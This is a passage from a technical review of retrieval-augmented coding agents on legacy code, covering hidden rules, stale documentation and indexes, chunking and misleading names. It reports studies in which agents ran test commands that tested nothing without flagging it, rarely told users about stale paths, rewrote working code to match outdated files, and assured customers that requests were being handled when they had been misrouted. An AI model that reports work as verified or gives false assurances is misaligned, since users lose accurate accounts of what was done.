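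The agent usually carried over explicit rules, which the old code expresses as a validation or an obvious database operation, but it tended to miss implicit ones. For example, the new version had no equivalent of `NaoEnergia`, an optional parameter that removes energy from a list of consumption types when it is switched on. The old program also blocks the deletion of certain consumption codes, including one whose value it loads from the database at startup. The agent left this out, along with the filters `IdCor > 0` and `IdMarca > 0`, which keep invalid records out of the lists of colours and brands. Alves and colleagues give these as examples and do not report separate success rates for explicit and implicit rules. Some of the missed rules were also in the code for screen forms, away from the main classes, so their location may explain the omissions just as well as the fact that they were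 implicit.

None of these rules is strictly unwritten. The parameter and the filters were in files the agent had, and a plain text search for `IdMarca` would find the filter. Only the value of the protected code was elsewhere, and a database query would retrieve it.

Asking a model for such rules directly may help. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, list a program's explicit and implicit rules before translating it. For the test, they wrote eight telecom and banking programs of 195 to 310 lines, each with at least three rules that appear only in things like default values and error handling. In one program, suspended accounts can only place orders to disconnect the service. The specification built from the model's list covered 92.3 per cent of the expected rules, and 90.2 per cent of its entries were correct. The code the model then wrote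 passed only 23 per cent of its tests, so finding the rules was easier than translating the programs, at least at this length. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same eight programs, which probably inflated the results.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' statement that tacit knowledge "exists only in developers' minds". PRAXIS gets its rules from the original functions or from the differences between them and the agent's versions. The codebase therefore contains these rules, but they are hard to find because they are undocumented and often scattered across several files. Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 notes and classed 35 per cent as business rules, 24 per cent as ways to use particular functions, 23 per cent as assumptions in one function about another, and 15 per cent as conventions for handling errors.

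Running the program is most useful when no single line of code contains the rule. No line in NIGHTBILL is written to bill customers twice, but running it twice on a copy of quarter-end data would reveal the double billing, if someone thought to try that test. The operators' knowledge is valuable partly because they know which test to run.

### Reasons and intentions

Running the code cannot show why someone wrote it that way. Status code 7 might mark accounts in a legal dispute or test accounts from 1998, and NIGHTBILL would behave the same in both cases. Anyone who wants to remove the check needs to know which meaning is correct.

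*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) notes that code does not determine a unique intent, set of requirements or architecture. In the study, models wrote documents describing all three for existing software, using project files and a map of the dependencies in the code. A coding agent then rebuilt 29 Python libraries, either from the statement of intent alone or with the requirements and architecture added. Adding these made the division into modules more like the original, raising a similarity score from 0.54 to 0.63 out of 1, but did not significantly change the pass rate on hidden tests. Shaw reports a similar pattern in several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture, where AI tools largely succeeded in recovering modules and dependencies from code but largely failed to recover the abstractions behind them.

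Some reasons are written down outside the code. For *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 63 changes to five well-known open-source Java projects. They read the message attached to each change, the comments in the code, and the related bug reports and discussions. They found the goal of the change recorded in 61 cases, but the need for it in only 34. They found rejected alternatives recorded for nine changes, and the constraints the programmers were under for none. In one message, the programmers wrote only that they were dropping support for a network feature called ALPN. Two bug reports gave the reason, which was that ALPN could crash the program on some Android phones. A team should therefore index its change history and bug reports before concluding that a reason is lost. Sun and colleagues did not search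 chats or mailing lists, which may hold more reasons. But they chose changes that were more likely to have a recorded reason, and many old systems predate such records.

Developers who build coding agents describe the same problem. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them between February and May 2026 and surveyed another 80. One said that when context isn't in the code, "no matter how good your RAG is, it is useless". That developer would ask whoever wrote the code, which the model had no way to do. Some teams write recurring pitfalls and conventions into instruction files for the agent, which 83.8 per cent of survey respondents rated as effective. Having the agent stop and ask a person was approved by 83.5 per cent, and supplying context gradually, in small amounts, by 73.1 per cent. Asking a person works only if the agent can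 detect the gap before answering. These figures are opinions, not measured improvements, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, where the author of a piece of code may be easier to find than at a firm that still runs NIGHTBILL.

Having a model write the knowledge down also creates a new source of error. Kleene, a system at the Japanese company GA technologies, turns reviewers' comments on past code changes into rules for an AI reviewer. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) report that in 627 of 974 discussions tested, a model given the same change failed to raise the reviewer's point in up to three attempts. This suggests that reviewers contribute much that models do not infer, although some of it may be personal preference.

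The researchers then compared 12 of the resulting rules, containing 56 clauses, with the original discussions. Only two clauses were explicit in the discussions, 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had said, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. In one discussion, a reviewer suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of IDs in a request. The model turned this into a rule and added a sensible reason of its own, that unlimited requests could slow the system down or leave it open to attack.

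An addition of this kind would be more dangerous in a note about status code 7. The original comments may also be nearly as useful as the rewritten rules. In a small test with ten problems, an AI reviewer caught eight when given only the original discussion and ten when given the rule, a difference that could easily be chance. A team that interviews its night-shift operators should therefore index the operators' own words, with names and dates, alongside any rule a model derives from them.

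## Outdated documentation and outdated indexes

Retrieved text can be out of date in three ways. A document may no longer match the code. The NIGHTBILL user guide, for example, gives a $50 limit on late fees that has been out of date since 2019. An index may also hold an earlier version of the code. An index built from a 2018 copy of the source files would return NIGHTBILL code with the old limit, while the live file has the new one. Or a document may be accurate but describe a different version of a library from the one installed. A team still using a 2023 release can easily retrieve this year's manual, which may leave out functions that its code depends on. Correcting the guide, rebuilding the index and finding the right manual each fix only one of these problems.

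Neither cosine similarity nor BM25 considers which text is current, so the search gives no warning that a passage is outdated. Suppose someone asks for the limit on late fees. The guide states it in plain English, while the code sets a field called LT-CHG-MAX to 75. Keyword search finds "late" and "fees" in the guide and neither word in the code. In semantic search, the distance from the question might be 0.25 for the guide and 0.6 for the code. The first term of Nobile and colleagues' formula, 1 / (1 + d), then gives the guide 0.80 and the code 0.63, and the other two terms concern names and kinds of text, not dates. Correcting the guide to $75 would hardly change its embedding, so the guide would rank first whether it was right or wrong.

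### How often references go stale

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for outdated references in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which coding agents load at the start of every session. Their June 2026 survey covered 612 of these files from a random sample of 356 public GitHub repositories. They used DOCER, an existing checker for README files. It picks out anything that looks like the name of a function, file or constant, then searches for it in the current source code and in the version from when the instruction file first appeared. A name counts as stale if it appears only in the older version.

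DOCER flagged at least one stale reference in 82 repositories, or 23.0 per cent. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 flagged names by hand and found that 32 were genuine (64 per cent), 12 were false alarms (24 per cent) and six were unclear (12 per cent). The false alarms were mostly common words that had once happened to occur in the code. At least half of the affected repositories had only a single flag, so false alarms alone could bring the true share well below 23 per cent. However, DOCER also misses any reference added to the file later. Treude and Baltes treat the figure as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise rate.

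DOCER would also miss the error in the NIGHTBILL guide, because the error is a wrong number rather than a name that no longer exists. Instruction files for AI tools are at most a few years old, whereas a manual from 2011 has had much longer to diverge from the code.

### A test command that tested nothing

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, November 2026) examined how outdated lines affect an agent's work. The researchers took three outdated lines from active open-source projects: a command for running tests, a procedure for adding a component, and the location of a piece of code. In each project, the files had moved but the line still gave the old path. The researchers planted 22 small bugs and had Claude Code fix each one with the line left stale, removed or corrected. They used two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with five to seven repeats,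 for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Outdated line | Left stale | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents followed an outdated line when the task led them to it. Every bug fix in the first project ended with a test run, but no fix in the third required the file that the outdated line named. Removing an outdated line was less effective than correcting it. In 20 runs without the procedure, the agents guessed the old folder from the code's layout.

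The stale test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so the test program found nothing to run and stopped with an error. But the agents had passed its output through `tail` or `head`, which keep only the last or first few lines, and the shell reported only that this last step had succeeded. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, a call that ran no tests was the first check of the finished repair.

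The agents nearly always recovered. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the right place, typically within two more calls, 98 of them by searching the repository. The agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with the stale test command, as often as with the corrected one. The extra work was modest. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run instead of 5.8, and there was no detectable difference for Haiku.

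The users mostly heard nothing about it. The final message mentioned the outdated path in 21 of the 133 runs. Sonnet reported the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when it usually ran into the problem while checking its repair, but in none of 20 when it ran into it earlier, while reproducing the bug. No agent proposed correcting the instruction file or edited it, so the next session would start with the same wrong line. (The task was to fix a bug, and nobody had asked for better documentation.)

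A missing folder is a fairly harmless kind of outdated information, because it eventually causes a visible error. The $50 limit in the guide never causes one, so the high recovery rate is little evidence of recovery from outdated facts of that kind.

### When a document and the code disagree

Agents behave differently when the outdated text gives instructions they can carry out. In an August 2026 experiment, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (*The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, 2026) gave agents a written engineering standard alongside working code that did the opposite. For example, the standard might require amounts of money in whole cents, while the code divided them as decimal fractions. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every disputed point, even when the researchers swapped the two practices so that the document prescribed the worse one.

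The researchers then compared a correct standard, a bad one and none at all. The agents wrote the better form every time when the standard agreed with the code, in 33 per cent of decisions when they had only the code to learn from, and never when the standard demanded the worse form. A team that can't correct an outdated standard would therefore do better to delete it. In the test-command experiment, removing a stale line also helped, though less than correcting it.

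In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested the same conflict again in October 2026 with newer models. They built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files prescribed one convention while all the existing code used another, such as `print` instead of the prescribed logging tool. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. Overall, 90.1 per cent of the agents' choices matched the file and 4.2 per cent matched the code.

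Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. On choices about money or configuration, however, it followed the file less than half the time. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software presents the instruction file as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. To test this, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever documentation disagreed with it. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4 per cent, the rewriting stopped,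 and the tests passed in every run.

That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since they never presented the same stale text as tool output. In RAG, a retrieved manual page normally reaches the model the same way as retrieved code, so it might have less influence than an instruction file. However, Chen and colleagues' falsified documentation did lead models to make errors. Mohammadi and colleagues don't establish whether the cause is a document's authority, its form or the order of reading.

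The remedy also works well partly because the code was right in all 40 projects. In practice, an instruction file may describe a convention that the team has just adopted and hasn't yet applied everywhere, in which case the agent should follow the file. The code may also be wrong. If the programmer who changed NIGHTBILL's limit to $75 made a typing error, the guide is the only record of the correct figure, and a rule that always prefers the code would hide the mistake. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments generally helped models repair bugs, but comments generated from the faulty code did not and could mislead the models, because they described the faulty behaviour as if it were intended. For an old system, it would be safer for the model to report both values and their sources than to choose one silently.

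### An index built from old code

When the index is stale, the prompt may contain nothing that contradicts the outdated code. In May 2026, *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues) tested this with 17 real changes to the arguments that functions take in five Python projects. The model had to write a short piece of code that called the changed function. The prompt contained the function's current definition, the definition from one commit (saved change) earlier, both or neither, and nothing in it showed which was current. The table gives the number of answers, out of 17, that called the function in the old way.

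| Definition in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 | 0 |
| Old only | 15 | 13 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 5 |

Without any definition, each model got only one answer right, so retrieval was necessary. The models mostly wrote calls that fitted neither version, whereas with the old definition they wrote plausible code that fitted the old version. In one case, the function `chop_cells` had gained a third argument, but the model supplied only two. A reviewer would probably find such an error harder to spot than an obvious guess.

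The current definition prevented most of these errors even when the old one was also present, and their order made no difference overall. This suggests that a system should ensure it retrieves the current text, even if it can't remove every old copy. The numbers are weak evidence about today's systems because the cases are few, the models are small and old, and the prompt instructed them to rely on the retrieved code. In the researchers' earlier trials, stronger models tended to ignore outdated snippets when the task specified the required version. In the NIGHTBILL example, however, the question about late fees doesn't specify a version, and a chunk of the program's own source code looks like the best evidence available.

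### Documentation for another version

A model can write code that fails even when it has the right documentation for a library. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries that were too recent for 11 older models, including GPT-4o-mini, to have learned in training. They asked the models to write a short program using each changed or new function. When the models received only a brief note about the change, about 75 per cent of the programs used the function, and 42.55 per cent of those ran. With the full documentation as well, 66.36 per cent ran. Asking the models to reason first, or to check their code against the documentation and revise it, improved the rate by about another 11 per cent.

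Ashik and colleagues attribute the failures to a conflict between the documentation and what the models learned in training, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the cause. In 97 of the 270 cases the function was new, so the models had not learned an old version of it. Among the programs that failed to adopt a change, 42.1 per cent left the function out and 16.4 per cent used the old one. Many of the programs that did adopt the change failed because of wrong parameters, which a stronger model may well get right.

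Naming the version in the prompt doesn't reliably produce code for that version either. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, July 2026) tested 17 models on writing code for three releases of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. The prompt named the release but included no documentation. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts for version 0.43, 43 per cent for version 1.3 and 85 per cent for version 2.0. When asked for version 1.3, GPT-5.4 running in Codex CLI apparently wrote for version 2.0 anyway, since only 25 per cent of its programs passed on version 1.3 but 69 per cent passed on version 2.0.

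The scoring somewhat understates the models' performance on version 1.3. Code that ran but triggered a warning about a feature due for removal counted as a failure, and such warnings were a common reason for failure among the stronger models. Still, an old system may well be stuck on an intermediate release like this. Rasyidi and Faiz also gave the models the error message and Qiskit's migration notes and asked them to repair code that had stopped working on a newer release. The repairs succeeded in 19 to 59 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, and worked much better for version 2.0 than for 1.3.

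Searching the web may not help, because the newest manual is often the easiest to find. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), which sets tasks that each require a particular version of a Python library, reports that the coding assistant Zencoder failed a task in which the correct mathematical function depended on the installed version, even though it could search the web.

### Missing rules compared with superseded ones

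A team with limited time has to decide whether to fill gaps in its documentation or remove old versions first. The best comparison comes from customer support, not programming. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) had models read a company's documents and chats and build a support agent from them. The finished agents all ran on the same model, 5.6 Sol, and handled tickets from simulated customers. A program checked whether each ticket ended in the state that company policy required.

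In one part of the November 2026 study, seven models built agents from several versions of the same small collection, and each agent handled the same 67 tickets. In one version, the researchers deleted the decisive clauses from two rules, so that the right response was to leave a field alone or pass the ticket to a person. The median pass rate fell by 15 percentage points. In another, they added old drafts and archived pages that contradicted the current rules, and accuracy did not fall. However, the contradictory pages carried dates or labels, which pages in an old company wiki often lack. Devanathan and colleagues acknowledge that unmarked pages are harder to deal with.

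The worst failures occurred when information was missing and an outdated page covered the same subject. When the researchers deleted the clause naming the team that handles exports of audit logs, the agents from six of the seven builders failed every ticket on the subject. They sent the requests to a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and assured the customers that the requests were being handled. The same could happen with status code 7 if somebody found an old memo that gave it an earlier meaning.

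Old versions did more harm in a larger test, set in an airline with more than 10,000 documents. Agents could cope with a few, and those that held three or four old versions of the rule in a hotel refund case passed all 14 attempts. But on tickets where the agent had every rule it needed, the pass rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three when there were six or more old versions. The comparison was not controlled, and rules that change often may also be more complicated. Each combination of model and design also ran only once.

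Rewriting the documents gave agents some protection against outdated rules. Agents that worked from the raw documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was 3 to 7 points when the builder had condensed the documents into notes, a graph or a set of prompts and updated these at every stage. Rewriting replaces the old rule with the new one, whereas a raw collection keeps both. However, rewriting also reintroduces the risk that a generated note is wrong.

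### What each remedy can fix

Re-indexing on every change keeps old code out of the index, provided that the system notices every change. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a careful way to do it:

1. The indexer reads from a fixed snapshot of the files, builds the new index out of sight and switches to it in one step, so no search returns a mixture of old and new.
2. Every search result carries a label that identifies its snapshot.
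3. Before passing a result to the model, the system compares the label with the files that the agent is working on. If they don't match, it withholds the result.
4. While the index is being rebuilt, plain text search on the live files takes its place.

The system needs a fingerprint of each relevant file's contents as well as the number of the last commit, because two programmers can start from the same commit and make different edits that neither has committed. Stored answers to earlier searches need the same check, or the system will return old text after the index has changed. Jarmak found no evidence for any particular refresh interval, and the only study behind this advice, by Weng and colleagues, covers 17 cases. Re-indexing does not fix the NIGHTBILL guide, because the guide itself is outdated.

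Dates and version labels are easy to add, and Weng and colleagues suggest attaching them to retrieved snippets, though they haven't tested the idea. The results with dated drafts in the support study are encouraging. However, a date shows when someone saved a text, not whether it is still true. Most of the 2011 guide may still be correct, and moving it to a new server in 2024 could make it look more recent than the 2019 change to the code. At one stage of the support study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected documents by modification date and missed newly added files, and its agent's pass rate dropped sharply. Version labels for libraries are more dependable. A team can usually find the installed version in the project's files and limit the search to the matching manual.

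Consistency checks deal with the outdated document itself. A script can easily find references to files that no longer exist, but it can't judge whether a sentence about how a program behaves is still true. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested how well a model can do this on a personal repository of notes and scripts, using 47 statements already known to be stale and 20 planted errors. A single audit by Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known stale statements on average, and at least 93 per cent of what it reported was correct. The test somewhat favoured the model, because an earlier audit by a model had already found 22 of the 47. A team could therefore act on most of what such an audit reports, but an audit that finds nothing would not mean that the documentation is up to date.

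Narrow automatic checks were more reliable, but only for the one fact they covered. The repository's documentation stated how many task guides it contained, and agents kept failing to update the number. A check that rejected any commit with the wrong count prevented the error in all three trials, and the error came back without it. A similar check could compare the limit in the NIGHTBILL guide with the value in the code, but someone would first have to notice that the two should match.

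Reading live files avoids a stale index, and in the support study it also raised pass rates by 9 to 10 points over an index of the same documents. One likely reason is that an agent that opens a whole file can see that it is marked as a draft. But live files can still be wrong. All the agents that ran the dead test command were working on live files, and an agent that opens the live NIGHTBILL guide will find the old $50 limit. It would have to open the code as well to find the new limit, and nothing in the guide indicates that it should.

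## Poor code structure and misleading names

Poor structure and misleading names can make a search fail even when the code is current, complete and fully indexed. A chunk is useful only if the model can understand it without the rest of the program, and a search will find it only if it shares some wording or meaning with the question. Chunks of old code often meet neither condition.

### Routines cut in two

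The simplest fault is splitting code in the middle of a method. *cAST* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a fixed-size splitter cut through a method called `compute_stats`, so the model's input didn't show what the method returned. The model then generated code based on a wrong assumption about the missing part.

The same could easily happen to NIGHTBILL. Suppose the paragraph that charges late fees runs from line 400 to line 489. Line 405 skips accounts with status code 7, and line 470 calculates the fee. One chunk ends at line 440 and the next begins at line 426, an overlap of 15 lines. The second chunk contains the calculation but not the exception. It has most of the fee fields, so it is a better match than the first chunk for a question about who pays late fees. A model that receives only this chunk will probably answer that every overdue account pays a late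 fee.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, cAST, splits code along its syntax tree, the nested structure of classes, functions and statements in a program. It keeps a class or function whole if it fits within the size limit, and otherwise splits it into smaller parts until each one fits. It then merges small neighbouring parts to fill up the chunks. On RepoEval, a code-completion test, this raised recall@5 by 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points over fixed-size chunks. The pass rate of StarCoder2-7B, a small model from 2024, rose by 5.5 points on average. On 300 real problem reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.3 to 2.7 points depending on the embedding model, which is at most eight more problems solved.

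Wu and colleagues found almost no advantage for cAST in their larger comparison. Overlapping fixed-length windows did about as well on Python and only 1.1 points worse on Java. Storing each function as its own chunk did worst, scoring 3.6 to 5.6 points below the other methods on RepoEval. Functions were often too short to fill the available space, and this method also discarded all code outside functions. An index of COBOL paragraphs could have a similar gap, because a COBOL program declares its fields, and often their starting values, in a separate division above the paragraphs. If NIGHTBILL sets its $75 limit there, the index would not contain it.

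The choice of splitting method may matter little with a stronger model. In *MatClaw* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash answered 300 questions about pymatgen, a Python library for materials science. It got 97.0 per cent right with the best of three splitting methods and one to three points less with the other two, one of which used fixed-width chunks.

Splitting along syntax also requires code that a parser can read. For files the parser can't read, Jarmak recommends fixed windows marked with a failure flag, and warns that macros and configuration files can carry meaning that a syntax tree doesn't show. The code also needs natural divisions of a reasonable size. cAST has to cut a 2,000-line COBOL paragraph somewhere. Execution in COBOL can continue from one paragraph into the next, so even a paragraph kept whole may be only part of a routine.

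### Logic outside the program

A COBOL program usually depends on record layouts in shared files called copybooks. It also depends on scripts in Job Control Language (JCL), which tell the mainframe which programs to run and which files to give them. Tests built from single files leave out both the copybooks and the scripts.

Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOL-Coder*, trained a model specifically for COBOL. The larger version, with 14 billion parameters, solved 49.3 per cent of 146 short problems adapted from a Python test, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 16.4 per cent. Three professional COBOL developers ranked COBOL-Coder's answers against those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on ten tasks. They mostly preferred COBOL-Coder when the task was to write COBOL, but on the task built around a copybook, each developer ranked a different model first.

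The developers also said that a model would need to understand copybooks, shared data layouts, JCL and the dependencies between programs before they could use it in practice. It would also have to handle file and database errors predictably and allow a failed batch job to resume from a checkpoint. Three developers are a very small sample, but Dau and colleagues agree that their single-file tests cover neither shared copybooks nor the flow of control between programs. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can work on a real mainframe system.

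Even successful compilation can be misleading. Dau and colleagues collected their training programs from public repositories, where missing copybooks are a common reason for compilation errors, and used GPT-4o to repair the programs that didn't compile. A model repairing a program without its copybook has to remove or invent the missing definitions, so the repaired program may compile and still read every record incorrectly.

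Some connections between programs are set only at run time. Suppose NIGHTBILL calls another program to write a notice to each customer it charges. The line is `CALL NOTICE-PGM`, where NOTICE-PGM is a field that NIGHTBILL fills from a control file when it starts. The nightly JCL script determines which control file NIGHTBILL reads, and that file currently names NTC04. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, finds a call to an unknown program. A text search for NTC04 in the source code finds no caller. A model asked whether the company can delete NTC04 could reasonably answer that nothing uses it.

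In *SemanticForge* (2025), static analysis of 50 code repositories found an average of 48,200 links between items such as functions, classes and modules. Adding links recorded while tests were running raised the average to 63,100, so static analysis alone had missed nearly a quarter of the combined total. Not all of the extra links were calls, and the method needs tests, which an old system may not have. A log of the programs that the mainframe loads could fill part of the gap, but it would have to cover quarter-end and year-end jobs as well as an ordinary night's.

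### Near-duplicate routines

Programmers often copy a routine and change a few lines. If a company has a separate copy for each of six regions, all six will match a question about that routine almost equally well. The copies can fill the first five results, leaving no room for the record layout that the answer also depends on. The model may also answer from the wrong region's copy.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this. Horváth and Pietriková (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic and Quality-Aware Retrieval for Source Code Repositories*, indexed C programs from 56 students working on the same seven assignments. Their system removed copies that differed only in spacing and blank lines, but kept a copy if one variable had been renamed. Semantic search returned a relevant result in the top five for 12 of 15 questions. They did not measure how many places in the results near-duplicates took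 up.

*Better Call Grep* (2026) proposes merging retrieved chunks whose line numbers overlap or touch. This removes repetition within one file but not copies in different files. Deleting near-duplicates from the index would be risky, because the few lines that differ may contain the regional rule. It would be safer to group the copies in the results and show the model the differences.

Another option is to retrieve more code. Wu and colleagues found that raising the limit on retrieved code from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens improved completion by up to 4.2 points, while changing the search method made a difference of at most 1.1 points on RepoEval. However, *MRCoder* (2026) reports that adding retrieved blocks did not steadily improve pass rates, because irrelevant code came with the useful code. Neither experiment used a collection full of near-duplicates, where the extra results might be more copies.

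### Retrieval in WeChat's private code

*A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that similar routines can also help models complete private code. The study used the C++ code behind WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Three senior developers chose 100 functions from production systems, and 26 open models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters tried to complete them using code retrieved from 1,669 internal projects.

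The code needed a lot of preparation. C++ programs share definitions through header files, which often include other headers in long chains. The programs also use macros, short names that the compiler expands into code. WeChat also has files that a tool generates from short message definitions. Yang and colleagues followed each chain of headers to its end, rewrote the macros as functions, and indexed the message definitions instead of the generated files. They did not measure how much this helped, but an old C or COBOL system would probably need similar work.

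They compared two ways of retrieving code. In identifier-based retrieval, a model listed which names in the unfinished code needed explaining, and the system looked up their definitions. In similarity-based retrieval, the system searched for functions that resembled the unfinished one. The table gives CodeBLEU scores, which measure, out of 100, how closely the result matches the original function in wording, syntax and data flow.

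| Retrieved code | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 38.1 | 34.0 |
| Definitions of the functions used | 42.2 | 42.2 | 39.6 |
| Similar functions, keyword search | 55.1 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Similar functions, semantic search | 60.3 | 60.8 | 53.5 |
| Similar functions, both searches | 63.6 | 63.7 | 52.3 |

Retrieving similar functions helped far more than retrieving definitions. The scores may exaggerate this advantage because they don't depend on running the code, and code modelled on a similar function tends to resemble the original even if it contains an error. Combining keyword and semantic search worked well for most of the larger models. For 64 of the 100 functions, keyword search and the best semantic search had no results in common. Retrieved code didn't help every model; CodeLlama-70B, an older one, scored 22.5 without it and at most 19.2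 with it.

In practice, the system can search only with the unfinished code. When Yang and colleagues searched with the complete function instead, keyword search improved from 55.1 to 63.6 for DeepSeek-V3, but the best semantic search fell slightly, from 60.3 to 58.9. Keyword search apparently depends more on words that the programmer has not yet written. A person asking about an unfamiliar system has a similar difficulty, because they don't know which names the code uses.

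Three other WeChat developers rated the results for 52 of the functions. They preferred the combined search to a single method in about half the cases, and missing or incorrect logic accounted for about 52 per cent of the faults they marked. Yang and colleagues describe well-defined development practices at WeChat, and the functions they tested had passed rigorous checks. The results therefore show that retrieval can work on private code, but not that it works on badly kept code.

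### What happens when names are wrong

Models rely heavily on names to work out what code is for. In an example from *When Names Disappear* (2025), a model summarized the purpose of a piece of code that had its original names, but only described the code line by line after the researchers replaced them. Such descriptions would weaken any index that stores a generated explanation of each chunk, as Nobile and colleagues' does, because an explanation such as "adds field 3 to field 7" has almost nothing in common with a question about late fees.

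Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of names by renaming functions, parameters and variables without changing what the code did. The new names were similar words, placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, or names from an unrelated piece of code. The models were already old at the time of the study. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, except for code search, which used OpenAI's Text-embedding-3.

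| Task and measure | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Unrelated names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this description fit the code? (% correct) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Code search (mean reciprocal rank × 100) | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| One-sentence summary (word overlap with a reference) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completing a function (% passing tests) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

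Search became much less accurate. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the right result, so 47.2 is slightly worse than the 50 it would be if the right code always came second. Placeholders affected completion less, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with them than with the original names (89.4 against 86.2 per cent). Unrelated names lowered its score to 57.5 per cent.

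Wrong names also pushed the models towards particular wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini had to choose between a correct description of a piece of code and a description of the code from which the wrong names had been taken. It chose correctly 99 per cent of the time with either original names or placeholders, but only 76 per cent of the time with the wrong names. In one completion task, the code calculated how far numbers lay from their average. When it was named `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code to count even and odd numbers, although the lines it was given were calculating an average. When Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time, changing the function's name reduced the quality of summaries the most.

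The researchers tried showing the models examples of renamed code with correct answers, telling them that names might be unreliable, and having them replace the names with placeholders before answering. These measures recovered some of the loss in summaries but never all of it. Training smaller models on code with placeholders also helped. CodeT5's score on code with unrelated names rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score on ordinary code fell from 22.6 to 20.9.

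Changing a variable's name had almost no effect when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the types of 317 variables, such as number or list, using only cases where the nearby code determined the type. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. However, they changed only one name in each case, and most of the types were simple.

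This suggests that bad names in old code harm answers about its purpose more than answers about its mechanics. A model can often infer from the calculations that LT-CHG holds an amount of money, but it needs the name, a comment or a person to identify that amount as a late fee. Abbreviations like LT-CHG are probably less harmful than placeholders because they keep a hint of the meaning. Wrong names are worse than either. They can arise when a programmer reuses an existing field without renaming it, so that a field called FAX-NO now holds mobile numbers. Shen and colleagues made their changes artificially, so their figures can't show how often old code misleads a model in this way.

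A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did better with readable code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave it a readable version of a short graphics program with wrong names, and it corrected them in every test. After a tool had scrambled the program, the model kept the wrong names in all eight baseline runs, and in all five runs with a second program. It often described the operation correctly in a comment beside the wrong name. Telling it to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in any run, but asking for a fresh implementation removed most of the wrong names. The study covers only two programs, with few runs on readable code, and even tangled COBOL is more readable than scrambled JavaScript.

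A team could also have a model suggest better names for the index. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested this on 175,864 methods whose names an obfuscation tool had replaced. Letting a model explore the files was the best way to identify which names were meaningless. Supplying the enclosing class and the methods directly connected by calls worked better for recovering a suitable name. This remedy needs meaningful names nearby, and a program whose fields all have cryptic names has few. The index should keep the original name beside any suggestion, since the suggestion is a guess and programmers will still search for the original.

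### Dependency graphs and module summaries

A dependency graph records which parts of a program call, include or use which others. When a search finds one part, the system can also retrieve the parts linked to it, even if they share no words with the question. For example, it could start at the fee paragraph in NIGHTBILL and follow the COPY line to ACCTREC.

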